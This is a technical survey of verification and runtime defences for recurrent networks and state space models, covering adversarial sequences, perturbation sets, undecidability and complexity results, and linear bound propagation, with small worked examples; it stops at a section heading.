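# Verifying recurrent neural networks and guarding them at run time against adversarial inputs: what can and cannot be certified

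## Recurrent networks, adversarial sequences and what a certificate states

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Each element, called a frame, may be a word, a slice of audio or a row of an image. Engineers have used RNNs for speech recognition, translation, sentiment analysis and malware classification, and a newer family, the state space models, has brought recurrence back into language models. The hidden state lets earlier frames influence how the network processes later ones, so an attacker who makes a small change to one frame can affect every output that follows.

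Researchers address this with verification and runtime guards. Verification tries to prove, before a network is used, that no input in a stated set can produce a wrong output. A runtime guard monitors the network's inputs, states or outputs during use and flags or blocks suspicious ones. The assurance each provides depends on which inputs it covers and for how many steps.

### How the state changes from step to step

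The simplest design, the vanilla RNN, computes its new state as

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b).$$

The vector $x_t$ is the frame at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous step. The initial state $h_0$ is usually zero. Training sets the weight matrices $W_x$ and $W_h$ and the bias $b$, which are the same at every step. The function tanh maps each coordinate separately to a value between −1 and 1. After the last step, $T$, a classifier computes one score per class, $y = W_o h_T + b_o$, and outputs the class with the highest score.

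*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) illustrates the update with a network small enough to run by hand. The network has one neuron, weights of 1 and no bias, and it uses ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$, instead of tanh, so $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t + h_{t-1})$. The third column below gives the paper's run, and the fourth repeats it with the first input raised from 0.5 to 1.

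| Step | Input | State | State if the first input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

At the second step the network adds 1.5 to the stored 0.5 and gets 2. At the fourth it adds −3 to 1, and ReLU replaces the negative sum with 0. In the altered run, the extra 0.5 stays in the state for three steps, although the later inputs are unchanged, and then ReLU removes it. If the fourth input had been −1, the two runs would still have differed, ending at 0 and 0.5. How long a change lasts therefore depends on the weights and the later inputs.

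The long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and regulates it through gates. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, an early method for verifying recurrent networks, use these equations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_{ix} x_t + W_{ih} h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_{fx} x_t + W_{fh} h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_{gx} x_t + W_{gh} h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
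o_t &= \sigma(W_{ox} x_t + W_{oh} h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ returns values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate $f_t$ sets the fraction of each old cell value that is kept. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $g_t$ enters the cell, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes into the new hidden state. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, attribute the main difficulty of verification to the products in the last two lines. A proof about an LSTM has to enclose curved surfaces over two variables, not just a curve over one variable as for a vanilla RNN.

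The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has no separate cell state. One gate scales what the old state contributes to a candidate state. The new state is a weighted average of the candidate and the old state, and a second gate sets the weights for each coordinate.

State space models (SSMs) make the update linear in the previous state. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, write it for a single channel of the state as

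$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where the decay $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and the injection $u_t$ brings in new material. In Mamba, a language-model architecture of this type, each layer computes $a_t$ and $u_t$ from its own input over a short window of positions and never from the state. The gates of an LSTM or GRU do read the state. For a single Mamba layer the fate of a disturbance is thus easy to write down: once two runs receive the same coefficients again, the gap between their states shrinks by the factor $a_t$ at every step. A channel with a decay of 0.99 still holds a trace after a hundred tokens or so. Deep stacks are less tidy, since the upper layers take their inputs from the disturbed layers below and may not get the same coefficients back.

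### Adversarial sequences

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) extended adversarial examples from image classifiers to recurrent networks and called them adversarial sequences. For a classifier $f$ and a legitimate sequence $x$, the attacker looks for the smallest change $z$ such that $f(x+z) \neq f(x)$. If the output is a sequence, the attacker chooses a target $y^*$ and looks for the smallest $z$ that brings $f(x+z)$ within a tolerance of $y^*$. One measure of the change's size that they suggest is the number of steps altered.

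The main target was an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The attack picks a word and uses the gradient to find which way each coordinate of its embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the network, should move. It then substitutes the dictionary word that best matches those directions, and repeats the process until the classification flips. This succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that average 71.06 words. In one short review, replacing the opening "I" with "Excellent" was enough, though the resulting sentence clearly doesn't read as ordinary English.

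This first demonstration favored the attacker, who knew all the network's parameters and did not have to keep the altered text grammatical. The network had also been trained on the same reviews. A second experiment, on synthetic data, shows more directly how the hidden state carries the effect of an altered input to later steps. The attack altered the input mainly at steps 4 and 6 of a ten-step sequence and shifted the output at steps 5 and 8.

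An attacker can start altering a sequence before having all of it. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) treats the network as a dynamical system and computes each altered frame in constant time from the current original frame. The paper also gives conditions under which an adversarial perturbation always exists.

### One frame or many

To prove anything about attacks, a verifier needs a perturbation set, the set of altered inputs that the attacker is assumed able to submit. The usual choice is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each frame that the attacker may touch. In the most common version no coordinate of the frame moves by more than $\varepsilon$. For a clean sequence $X = [x_1, \dots, x_T]$ there are two natural sets:

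$$
\begin{aligned}
S_1 &= \bigcup_{t=1}^{T} \{X' : \|x'_t - x_t\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } x'_s = x_s \text{ for all } s \neq t\}\\
S_2 &= \{X' : \|x'_t - x_t\| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } t\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The one-frame set $S_1$ holds the sequences that differ from the original in exactly one of the $T$ frames. The multi-frame set $S_2$ allows all frames to change at once. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that $S_1$ is a proper subset of $S_2$, so robustness over $S_2$ implies robustness over $S_1$, but the converse fails.

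The one-neuron network shows how a one-frame certificate can fail to protect against changes to several frames. Suppose the inputs are 0.5 and 1.5, which lead to a final state of 2, and a classifier outputs "normal" whenever the final state is below 2.15. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. An attacker who changes one input can raise the state to at most 2.1, so a certificate that no one-frame change flips the label is correct. An attacker who adds 0.1 to both inputs raises the state to 2.2 and flips the label, but the certificate doesn't cover that change. On longer sequences, the certificate covers a tiny fraction of the possible changes. If each of 20 frames had ten possible replacements, there would be 200 one-frame alterations and roughly $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ sequences in the multi-frame set.

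The bound that Ko and colleagues derive for POPQORN lets every frame move by $\varepsilon$ simultaneously. They hold all frames but one fixed only in particular experiments, because a hard-to-notice attack on text changes as few words as possible and it is useful to know which single word is easiest to exploit. Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier certified defences for RNNs as one-frame methods, which is too sweeping for POPQORN. Since the same method can certify changes to one frame or to all of them, anyone reading a certified figure for a recurrent network has to check which the experiment allowed.

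Neither set is guaranteed to contain the swap of "I" for "Excellent", because both consist of balls around word vectors, and whether another word's vector falls inside a ball depends on $\varepsilon$.

### Queries and their possible answers

Jacoby and colleagues write a verification query as $\langle P, N, Q, T_{\max} \rangle$, where $P$ is an input condition, $N$ is a network, $Q$ is an output condition and $T_{\max}$ is a number of steps. By convention, $Q$ describes the bad outcome. A program then checks whether any input satisfying $P$ leads to an output satisfying $Q$ within $T_{\max}$ steps. If none does, the property holds.

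Their example again uses the one-neuron network, run for five steps with every input between −3 and 3. The property to prove is that the output never reaches 16. It holds because each step adds at most 3 to the state, so the output never exceeds 15. If the threshold is lowered to 15, the property fails, because five inputs of 3 produce an output of exactly 15. That sequence is a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network.

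The remaining answer is "unknown". Suppose that a verifier does not track the state exactly and instead uses the true but loose bound that the state stored before step $t$ is at most $4(t-1)$. At step 5 this bound allows a stored value of 16 and hence an output of 19, so the verifier cannot rule out that the output reaches the threshold of 16, although no real input makes it do so. As Jacoby and colleagues point out, such an apparent violation may depend on a stored value that the network can never produce. The answer stays "unknown" until someone finds an actual input that causes a violation or tightens the bound enough to rule one out.

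Robustness can be stated in the same form. $P$ is the perturbation set around one sequence, and $Q$ is the condition that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, certify a sequence if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, for all frames within $\varepsilon$ of the originals. Their program returns "Verified" or "Unknown". In one of their examples, the lower bound is 0.18 and the best rival's upper bound is 0.21, so the sequence fails the test. After they split the problem into two cases, the bounds are 0.23 and 0.19 in one case and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, so the sequence passes. They call the first result a false negative because the sequence was already robust, and a method with loose bounds produces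 many such results.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when it is false, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query within its scope. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Exact methods encode the network as a logical or integer-programming problem and give precise answers, but they scale poorly. Approximate methods are faster because they use relaxation, which encloses nonlinear functions in simpler bounds. They remain sound but are usually incomplete.

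The rules of the field's annual contest show how much soundness matters in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. If two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce an input that the organisers could run. A wrong proof is harder to expose, so the contest included some problems with hidden counterexamples and others whose answers the organisers knew from how they had built them. One entrant, SobolBox, estimated output ranges by sampling, and its own description calls the resulting proofs "high-confidence but unsound". The contest is less useful for judging verifiers for recurrent networks. Several tools are advertised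 as supporting these networks, but the report's overview of network types lists no recurrent ones, though it omits some of the newest benchmarks.

A sound proof may also not cover the running system, because most proofs concern a network that computes with real numbers, while deployed networks round. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to the real-arithmetic network and not to one deployed in 32-bit arithmetic, although they recheck most of their reported results with outward rounding. Rounding hardly matters for an input far from the decision boundary, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict can depend on numerical details of execution for inputs extremely close to it.

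Researchers summarise many queries by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust for a given perturbation set. The competition report gives an example in which a feedforward image classifier was right on 83.54% of clean test images and the verifier certified 66.04%. The difference of 17.5 percentage points includes both images for which the verifier found an adversarial alteration and images on which it ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. Timeouts made up 6.58% of the queries. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robustness, and a low value may reflect a fragile network or a weak verifier.

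Testing bounds the true value from the other side. *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) searches for failing inputs by pushing a network's hidden states away from their normal dependence on one another. Each failure it finds is real, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

Verifiers built for ordinary feedforward networks, which have no loop, can handle recurrent ones through unrolling. One copies the network once per time step and feeds the state of each copy into the next. For four steps the one-neuron example becomes

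$$h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)))).$$

For a fixed number of steps, the unrolled network computes exactly what the original computes, so anything proved about either network holds for both. A proof about the unrolled network does not cover longer sequences, and that network grows with every step added.

### Certificates and runtime guards

A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. The proof is available before the network is deployed, and no attacker who stays within the set can violate the property, even with full knowledge of the network and the proof. A certificate does not monitor inputs at run time. If a sequence lies outside every certified set, the certificate does not apply to it, even if the network's output is plainly wrong.

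A runtime guard checks each input as it arrives, including inputs nobody anticipated. Unlike a certificate, it normally comes with measured detection and false-alarm rates instead of a proof, and those rates hold for the attacks used in the test. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, may evade the guard much more often. A method's name does not reliably indicate which kind of assurance it provides. RNN-Guard, for example, computes bounds and trains networks in advance, but does not monitor the network while it runs.

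## Theorems on which verification questions can be decided

Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks that run for a fixed number of steps, because exact methods can answer any query about the unrolled network. If a recurrent network has unlimited precision and no limit on the number of steps, no program can answer every query about it correctly. Such a network can carry out any computation that a computer can, so predicting what it will eventually do is as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

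### A tape stored in one number

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine. It has a finite set of control states, a tape of symbols that can grow without limit, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The halting problem is to decide whether a given machine ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for all machines, which makes it undecidable.

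A hidden state has a fixed number of coordinates, so it needs some way to hold a tape of any length. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag found one in 1991, which was to store the tape in the digits of a single number. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, use a base-4 version in which the bit 0 becomes the digit 1 and the bit 1 becomes the digit 3. The word 101 then becomes 0.313 in base 4:

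$$x = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{3}{64} = \tfrac{55}{64}.$$

If the first digit is 1, the number lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 3, the number lies between 3/4 and 1. The gap between these ranges allows a continuous function to read the digit:

$$\mathrm{lead}(x) = 1 + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34).$$

For 55/64 this gives 3. To remove the digit, the network computes $4x - \mathrm{lead}(x)$, which is 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, the code for 01. To put a 0 in front, it divides by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 23/64, or 0.113 in base 4, the code for 001.

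Ordinary binary would not work. In base 2, 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, so two different tapes would share a code. The first bit would also jump from 0 to 1 at 1/2, and a ReLU network cannot reproduce that jump because it computes a continuous function.

A number handled this way behaves as a stack, a list read and changed only at its top. Two stacks can represent a tape, with one holding the cells to the left of the head and the other holding the cell under the head and everything to its right. When the head moves right, the network takes a digit off the second stack and puts a digit on the first.

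Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, work out the weights for a network whose activation function clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. Their one-stack version encodes the stack in base 10 using the digits 1 and 3. It needs a hidden state of 21 coordinates and makes four updates for each input symbol. The first update finds the top of the stack, and the second combines it with the input. The third computes the result of every possible stack operation and sets all but the correct one to zero. The fourth copies that result back. With a second stack, the network can simulate any Turing machine, so it is Turing complete.

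The construction relies on numbers with unlimited digits and on unlimited computing time between input symbols, and deployed networks have neither. A 32-bit fixed-point number holds 16 base-4 digits, so the simulated tape would run out after 16 cells. As Cotterell and colleagues point out, any network running on a real computer is at most a finite-state machine.

### Rice's theorem for recurrent networks

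Turing completeness directly makes it undecidable whether the neuron that signals halting ever switches on. Users are more likely to ask about a network's input-output behaviour, such as whether it is robust. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) prove a theorem that covers nearly all such questions in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

They call a property extensional if it depends only on the function that a network computes and not on how the network computes it. Number all the networks in their model, and let $\psi_n$ be the function that network $n$ computes. This function may be undefined on some inputs, because the network may never halt on them. A property $P$, understood as the set of networks that have it, is extensional if

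$$\psi_m = \psi_n \implies (m \in P \iff n \in P).$$

A property of a network is extensional if it depends only on the function the network computes. Robustness is extensional because networks with identical outputs are equally robust, but running time is not, since a fast network and a slow one can compute the same function. Every extensional property is undecidable unless all networks have it or none do. Henry Rice proved the same theorem for Turing machines in 1953.

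Dantsin and Wolpert extend Rice's theorem to their networks by translating between networks and Turing machines. They number all finite sequences of vectors, so that a network that maps sequences to sequences computes a function from numbers to numbers. They then show that one algorithm can turn any of their networks into a Turing machine that computes the same function, and another can do the reverse. Rice's theorem holds for every model of computation that algorithms can translate to and from Turing machines in this way.

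No program can decide for every network whether it is robust, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Dantsin and Wolpert call a network robust if its function is continuous wherever it is defined, meaning that for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that moving the input by less than $\delta$ moves the output by less than $\epsilon$. Let $D$ be a network that is not robust, such as one that outputs 0 for negative inputs and 1 for all others. Given a Turing machine $M$ and an input $w$, we can build a network that first simulates $M$ on $w$ and then runs $D$ on its own input. If $M$ halts, the new network computes the same function as $D$ and is not robust. If $M$ never halts, the new network never outputs anything, so its function has no input at which continuity could fail, and it counts as robust. Testing the new network for robustness would therefore reveal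 whether $M$ halts on $w$.

The theorem depends heavily on its definition of a network. Dantsin and Wolpert's "RNN machine" has infinitely many registers, each able to hold an arbitrarily large number. It can add vectors, multiply them by matrices and apply ReLU, but it also has control instructions that increase or decrease a register, jump to another instruction or halt. These control instructions alone are as powerful as a Turing machine, and the translation from Turing machines uses only them, so the undecidability does not depend on the neural operations.

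A vanilla RNN that runs for a fixed number of steps has no jumps and computes a continuous function, so it is always robust under this definition, and the question is trivial. The theorem also applies to the property that certificates address, that no sequence within $\varepsilon$ of a given one changes the label, because that property is extensional too. But the theorem is about RNN machines, and it leaves open whether that property is decidable for networks without the control instructions. Dantsin and Wolpert note that algorithms may exist for restricted classes of networks, just as verified software exists despite Rice's theorem.

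### How the time bound changes the difficulty

Bournez and colleagues prove undecidability without control instructions. They repeatedly apply a ReLU network $N$ with four neurons per layer to its own output, $x_{k+1} = N(x_k)$, where the state $x_k$ consists of four numbers between 0 and 1. The network receives no input after the start, so an attacker can choose only the initial state. The undecidable question is whether any point in a given set of starting points, Init, ever reaches a given set of bad states, Acc.

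Both sets are convex, meaning they contain the line segment between any two of their points. This matches practice, because the usual perturbation set limits each coordinate separately and is therefore a convex box.

Convexity also blocked earlier proofs. The simulation is correct only on valid encodings, which are numbers whose base-4 digits are all 1 or 3. Any two valid encodings have invalid numbers between them, so nearly every point of a box is invalid. The simulator's behaviour on invalid points is unspecified, and it might carry one of them into Acc. The answer to the query would then be "yes" even if the Turing machine never halts.

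Adding a network in front to convert every point of the box into a valid encoding would not work, because every continuous map from the box to the valid encodings sends the whole box to one point. The box is convex and therefore connected, so its image under a continuous map is also connected, and the only connected subsets of the valid encodings are single points.

Bournez and colleagues solve this by detecting invalid points instead of converting them. The first coordinate of the state holds the left part of the tape, the second holds the control state and the right part, the third is scratch space, and the fourth is a validity flag that starts at 0. Before each simulated step, the network applies a function err to four times the stored number. Between 0 and 4, err is zero on the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, which correspond to the leading digits 1 and 3, and positive elsewhere.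 A similar check covers the control state.

Suppose the first coordinate is 1/3, which is 0.111… in base 4. Four times that is 4/3, so err is 0 and the flag stays at 0. If the first coordinate is instead 1/8, which is 0.02 in base 4, four times that is 1/2, and err is 1/2. The flag stores the largest error so far, so it rises to 1/2 and never decreases. Acc contains only states whose flag is 0, so the invalid point can't reach it. The flag doesn't detect invalid digits that the machine never reads, but those can't affect the run.

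The simulation must also be exact. Each shift of the tape multiplies a coordinate by 4, so an error of $e$ grows to about $4^k e$ after $k$ shifts. An approximate simulator would have to be larger for longer runs, so no fixed network could simulate runs of every length.

Given an exact simulator, the difficulty of the query depends on how it states the limit $T$ on the number of steps:

- If the query writes $T$ in unary, as a row of $T$ marks, reachability is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed starting point quickly by running the network, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.
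- If the query writes $T$ in binary, 30 digits suffice for a limit of a billion steps. The problem is then NEXP-complete, as hard as any problem whose solutions take exponential time to check.
- With no limit, the problem is undecidable.

The argument that puts the first case within NP also explains how exact verifiers work. If each ReLU is fixed as on or off at each step, the whole computation becomes linear, and the query becomes a set of linear inequalities that a standard solver handles efficiently. But the number of on-off patterns can double with every neuron and every step. A certificate has to rule out every starting point, and that version of the problem is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that an NP problem has no solution.

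Verification of ReLU networks has been known to be NP-hard since 2017. The new result shows that it remains NP-hard even with only four neurons per layer, and that no verifier for unlimited running times can be both sound and complete, even for these narrow networks.

For smooth activation functions such as tanh, whether an algorithm can decide the exact question depends on contested mathematical hypotheses. Bournez and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance $\delta$. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within $\delta$ of Acc and "no" if every output stays more than $2\delta$ away, and it may answer either way in between. This looser problem is still NP-complete for networks with six neurons per layer when the limit is written in unary. Its complexity is open when the limit is written in binary. The theorem covers layers in which each neuron applies one function of one variable,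 but not the products in LSTM and GRU gates.

### State space models

Alsmann and Lange (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* that the linear update of state space models does not, in general, make them easier to analyse. They study satisfiability, which asks whether some input text makes the model accept. Many safety questions reduce to it. For instance, checking that a model rejects every text containing a suspicious symbol amounts to asking whether it accepts some text that contains one.

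Without limits on length or precision, satisfiability is undecidable. The proof does not make the model simulate a computer. The text itself is the record of a computation, and the model only has to check the record. The computer in question is a Minsky machine, which has a finite control and two counters that it can increase, decrease or test for zero. Its halting problem is undecidable too. Each token of the text names an action and the control state to which it leads, and three layers do the checking:

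1. The first layer adds up the increases and decreases, which gives the value of both counters at each position.
2. The second recovers the previous control state and checks that the machine's rules and the counter values allow the action.
3. The third counts the violations.

The model accepts a text if there are no violations and the last control state is the final one. It therefore accepts some text exactly when the Minsky machine halts.

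The network recovers the previous state with another digit trick. For each bit $x_t$, the second layer computes $h_t = \tfrac14 h_{t-1} + x_t$. If the current and previous bits are both 0, $h_t$ is at most 1/12. If the current bit is 0 and the previous one was 1, $h_t$ is between 1/4 and 1/3. The ranges for the other two cases start at 1 and 5/4. The four ranges don't overlap, so a small feedforward network can determine the previous bit from $h_t$.

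This proof needs little numerical precision because the largest numbers are the counters, and 20 bits are enough to count to a million. Alsmann and Lange show that satisfiability stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

Either of two restrictions common in practice makes the problem decidable. One is a limit on the length of the text. If the query gives the limit in unary, satisfiability is NP-complete; it is in NP because one can guess a text and run the model on it. The other is a fixed number of bits per value. The model then has finitely many possible states, so in a long enough text the combined state of all layers must repeat. Cutting the tokens between two occurrences of the same state from an accepted text leaves a shorter text that the model also accepts. So if a model with $L$ layers, $d$ dimensions and $b$ bits per value accepts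 some text, it accepts a text of at most $2^{2Ldb}$ tokens.

With 2 layers, 16 dimensions and 8 bits, that bound is $2^{512}$, or about $10^{154}$. Searching through such texts still takes little memory, because a program can generate a text token by token and keep only the current states and a counter. Satisfiability is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. A diagonal model multiplies each coordinate of the state by its own coefficient, which may depend on the input, as in Mamba. For diagonal models with a constant bit-width of at least 6, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

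| Restriction | Iterated ReLU network, four neurons per layer | Diagonal state space model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Limit on steps or length, in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Limit on steps or length, in binary | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-hard, and within NEXPTIME |
| Constant number of bits, any length | Not studied | PSPACE-complete from 6 bits |

Alsmann and Lange prove the same upper bounds but weaker lower bounds for models whose coefficients do not depend on the input. Whether fixed coefficients make verification easier is an open question.

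### Comparing a network with an automaton

Another approach is to replace the network with something simpler, such as a finite automaton, and analyse that. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them according to the symbols it reads. If a network and an automaton agreed on every input, results about the automaton would also hold for the network. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) show in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm can decide in general whether they do.

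The result concerns ReLU networks used as language models, which assign a probability to every string, and automata that do the same. The proof uses an alphabet with a single letter, $a$. The automaton continues or stops with probability 1/2 at each step, so a string of $n$ letters has probability $1/2^{n+1}$. The network simulates a Turing machine in its hidden state, and one neuron stays at 0 unless the machine halts, when it switches to 1. While the neuron is at 0, the network gives equal scores to $a$ and to the end of the string, so its probabilities match the automaton's. After the switch, they differ. The two models are therefore equivalent exactly when the machine never halts.

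Therefore, no algorithm can compute any distance between such networks and automata, because the distance is zero exactly when the two are equivalent. Comparing only strings up to a given length is still EXP-hard when the length is written in binary, so some cases require exponential time.

If each of two models is known to have probabilities that sum to 1, a program can compare them approximately by deciding whether they assign any string probabilities that differ by more than $c$. It checks strings one by one until those checked have a total probability of at least $1 - c$ under both models. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most $c$ under either model, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than $c$. But earlier work cited by Marzouk and de la Higuera shows that no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network's probabilities sum to 1.

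Even under this assumption, the comparison is NP-hard for strings of limited length. The result extends to LSTMs and GRUs, and to networks that store each value in as few as 2 bits. However, it is weaker evidence about networks than it sounds, because the network in the proof has two neurons and ignores its hidden state, and all the difficulty comes from an automaton that encodes a logical formula. Methods that extract automata from trained networks have to use approximate equivalence tests in any case.

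### Finite precision and trained weights

On a real computer, every one of these questions about a given network is decidable in principle, because the network has finitely many states. With 32 bits per coordinate, though, the four-coordinate network of Bournez and colleagues has $2^{128}$ states, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. From any starting point, it must repeat a state within that many steps, after which it cycles through the same states. A program could follow the run until the first repeat, but in the worst case no computer could finish.

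The theorems concern worst cases, and their proofs use weights that people designed to simulate or check computations. If the simulated Turing machine is universal, meaning that it can run any program, even a single fixed network yields undecidable questions as the starting point varies. None of the proofs deals with trained weights, and an individual network may be easy to verify for sequences of any length. For example, suppose the one-neuron network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t + h_{t-1})$ starts at state 0 and receives no positive inputs. Every step from 0 leads back to 0, so the state never changes. A condition that every step preserves is called an invariant, and finding one can settle a question for a particular network even when no algorithm can settle it for all networks.

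The designed weights also make the Turing machine simulation magnify small differences fourfold at every shift of the tape, which a trained network may not do. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that reachability within a time limit is easier for networks whose update never increases the distance between two states. They add that the amount of computation exact verification takes in practice depends mainly on how many ReLUs can be on for some of the inputs in question and off for others, which varies by network and query.

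Alsmann and Lange's proof that satisfiability is undecidable for state space models uses counters that need a coefficient of exactly 1, so that they never lose a count. Mamba's decay stays below 1 in exact arithmetic, so the proof does not directly apply to it. The proof therefore leaves open whether satisfiability is undecidable for models whose memory always fades.

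## Computed bounds for one input over a fixed number of steps

Exact methods may have to examine every on-off pattern of a ReLU network's neurons. With 32 neurons and ten steps, there are up to $2^{320}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{96}$. Given one input sequence, a radius $\varepsilon$ and a number of steps, faster verifiers instead compute bounds on every class score. Ko and colleagues brought this approach to recurrent networks in 2019 with POPQORN, which uses linear bound propagation. The strongest general verifiers of 2026 are also based on this technique.

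### Substituting backward through time

A class score depends on the input frames through a chain of nonlinear steps, so no simple formula gives the largest score an attacker can reach. Linear bound propagation bounds each nonlinear function with one straight line above it and one below. The score then lies between two linear functions of the frames, whose extremes are easy to find.

Let $z_t = W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b$ be the pre-activation at step $t$, the vector to which the network applies tanh or ReLU. The method has four stages:

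1. Find an interval $[l, u]$ that contains each coordinate of $z_t$ for every allowed input.
2. Enclose the activation function between two lines over that interval.
3. Starting from the output, replace each activation with one of its lines and work back to the first frame.
4. Maximise the resulting linear function over the perturbation set.

ReLU is already a straight line on any interval that does not cross zero, so the second stage loses nothing there. If $l < 0 < u$, Lin and Hong use

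$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

For a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive, the verifier bounds the function between two parallel lines. The upper line joins the ends of the curve over the input interval, and the lower line passes through the origin. For tanh, the verifier uses lines that enclose the S-shaped curve over the interval.

Suppose a network runs for two steps and we want an upper bound on the score of class $j$. The score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h_2$, with weights $c_2$ from row $j$ of $W_o$. The verifier uses a coordinate's upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative, because a negative weight makes the score largest when the coordinate is smallest. Multiplying each weight by the slope of the chosen line gives a row of coefficients $\Lambda_2$ on $z_2$. Multiplying each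 weight by the line's intercept and adding the results gives a constant $\eta_2$.

Since $z_2$ contains $W_h h_1$, the bound now depends on the first hidden state with weights $c_1 = \Lambda_2 W_h$. Repeating the procedure gives $\Lambda_1$ and $\eta_1$, after which only the input frames and the fixed initial state remain. The largest value over the perturbation set is

$$\gamma_j^U = \Lambda_1 W_h h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{2}\Big(\Lambda_t W_x x_t + \varepsilon\,\|\Lambda_t W_x\|_q + \Lambda_t b + \eta_t\Big) + b_{o,j},$$

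where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the unaltered frames. The lower bound has the same form, with the choice of lines reversed and a minus sign before $\varepsilon$.

The term with $\varepsilon$ is the most an attacker can add by altering frame $t$. If the perturbation set limits the $p$-norm of the change, the formula uses the dual $q$-norm, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Suppose the bound depends on two input coordinates with coefficients 3 and −4, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If each coordinate can move by up to 0.1, the attacker can gain $0.1 \times (3+4) = 0.7$ by raising the first and lowering the second. If the Euclidean length of the change is at most 0.1, the largest gain is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 0.5$.

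The bound has one such term per frame. With all the terms included, it covers attacks on every frame at once. To certify against an attack on any single frame, the verifier keeps only that frame's term, repeats the calculation for each frame and takes the worst result.

The intervals in the first stage come from the same calculation. To bound $z_5$, the verifier treats it as the output and substitutes back through the four earlier steps. Each later interval requires a longer pass, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

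The one-neuron network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t + h_{t-1})$ is small enough to bound by hand. Let the clean inputs be 0 and 2, and let $\varepsilon$ be 1. The first pre-activation is $x_1$, which lies between −1 and 1, so the enclosing lines are $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1/2$. The second pre-activation is at least 0.5 according to these lines, so the second ReLU is active and needs no relaxation. Substituting gives

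$$x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1 \;\le\; h_2 \;\le\; x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12.$$

Over the allowed inputs, the left side is at least 0.5 and the right side is at most 4. The network's actual range is 1 to 4. The upper bound is exact, but the lower bound is 0.5 too low because the lower line allows a first state of −0.5, which ReLU cannot output. If a classifier accepts the sequence whenever the final state is at least 0.8, no allowed change can make it reject the sequence, but the verifier has to return "unknown" because its lower bound is below 0.8.

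### How relaxation error grows

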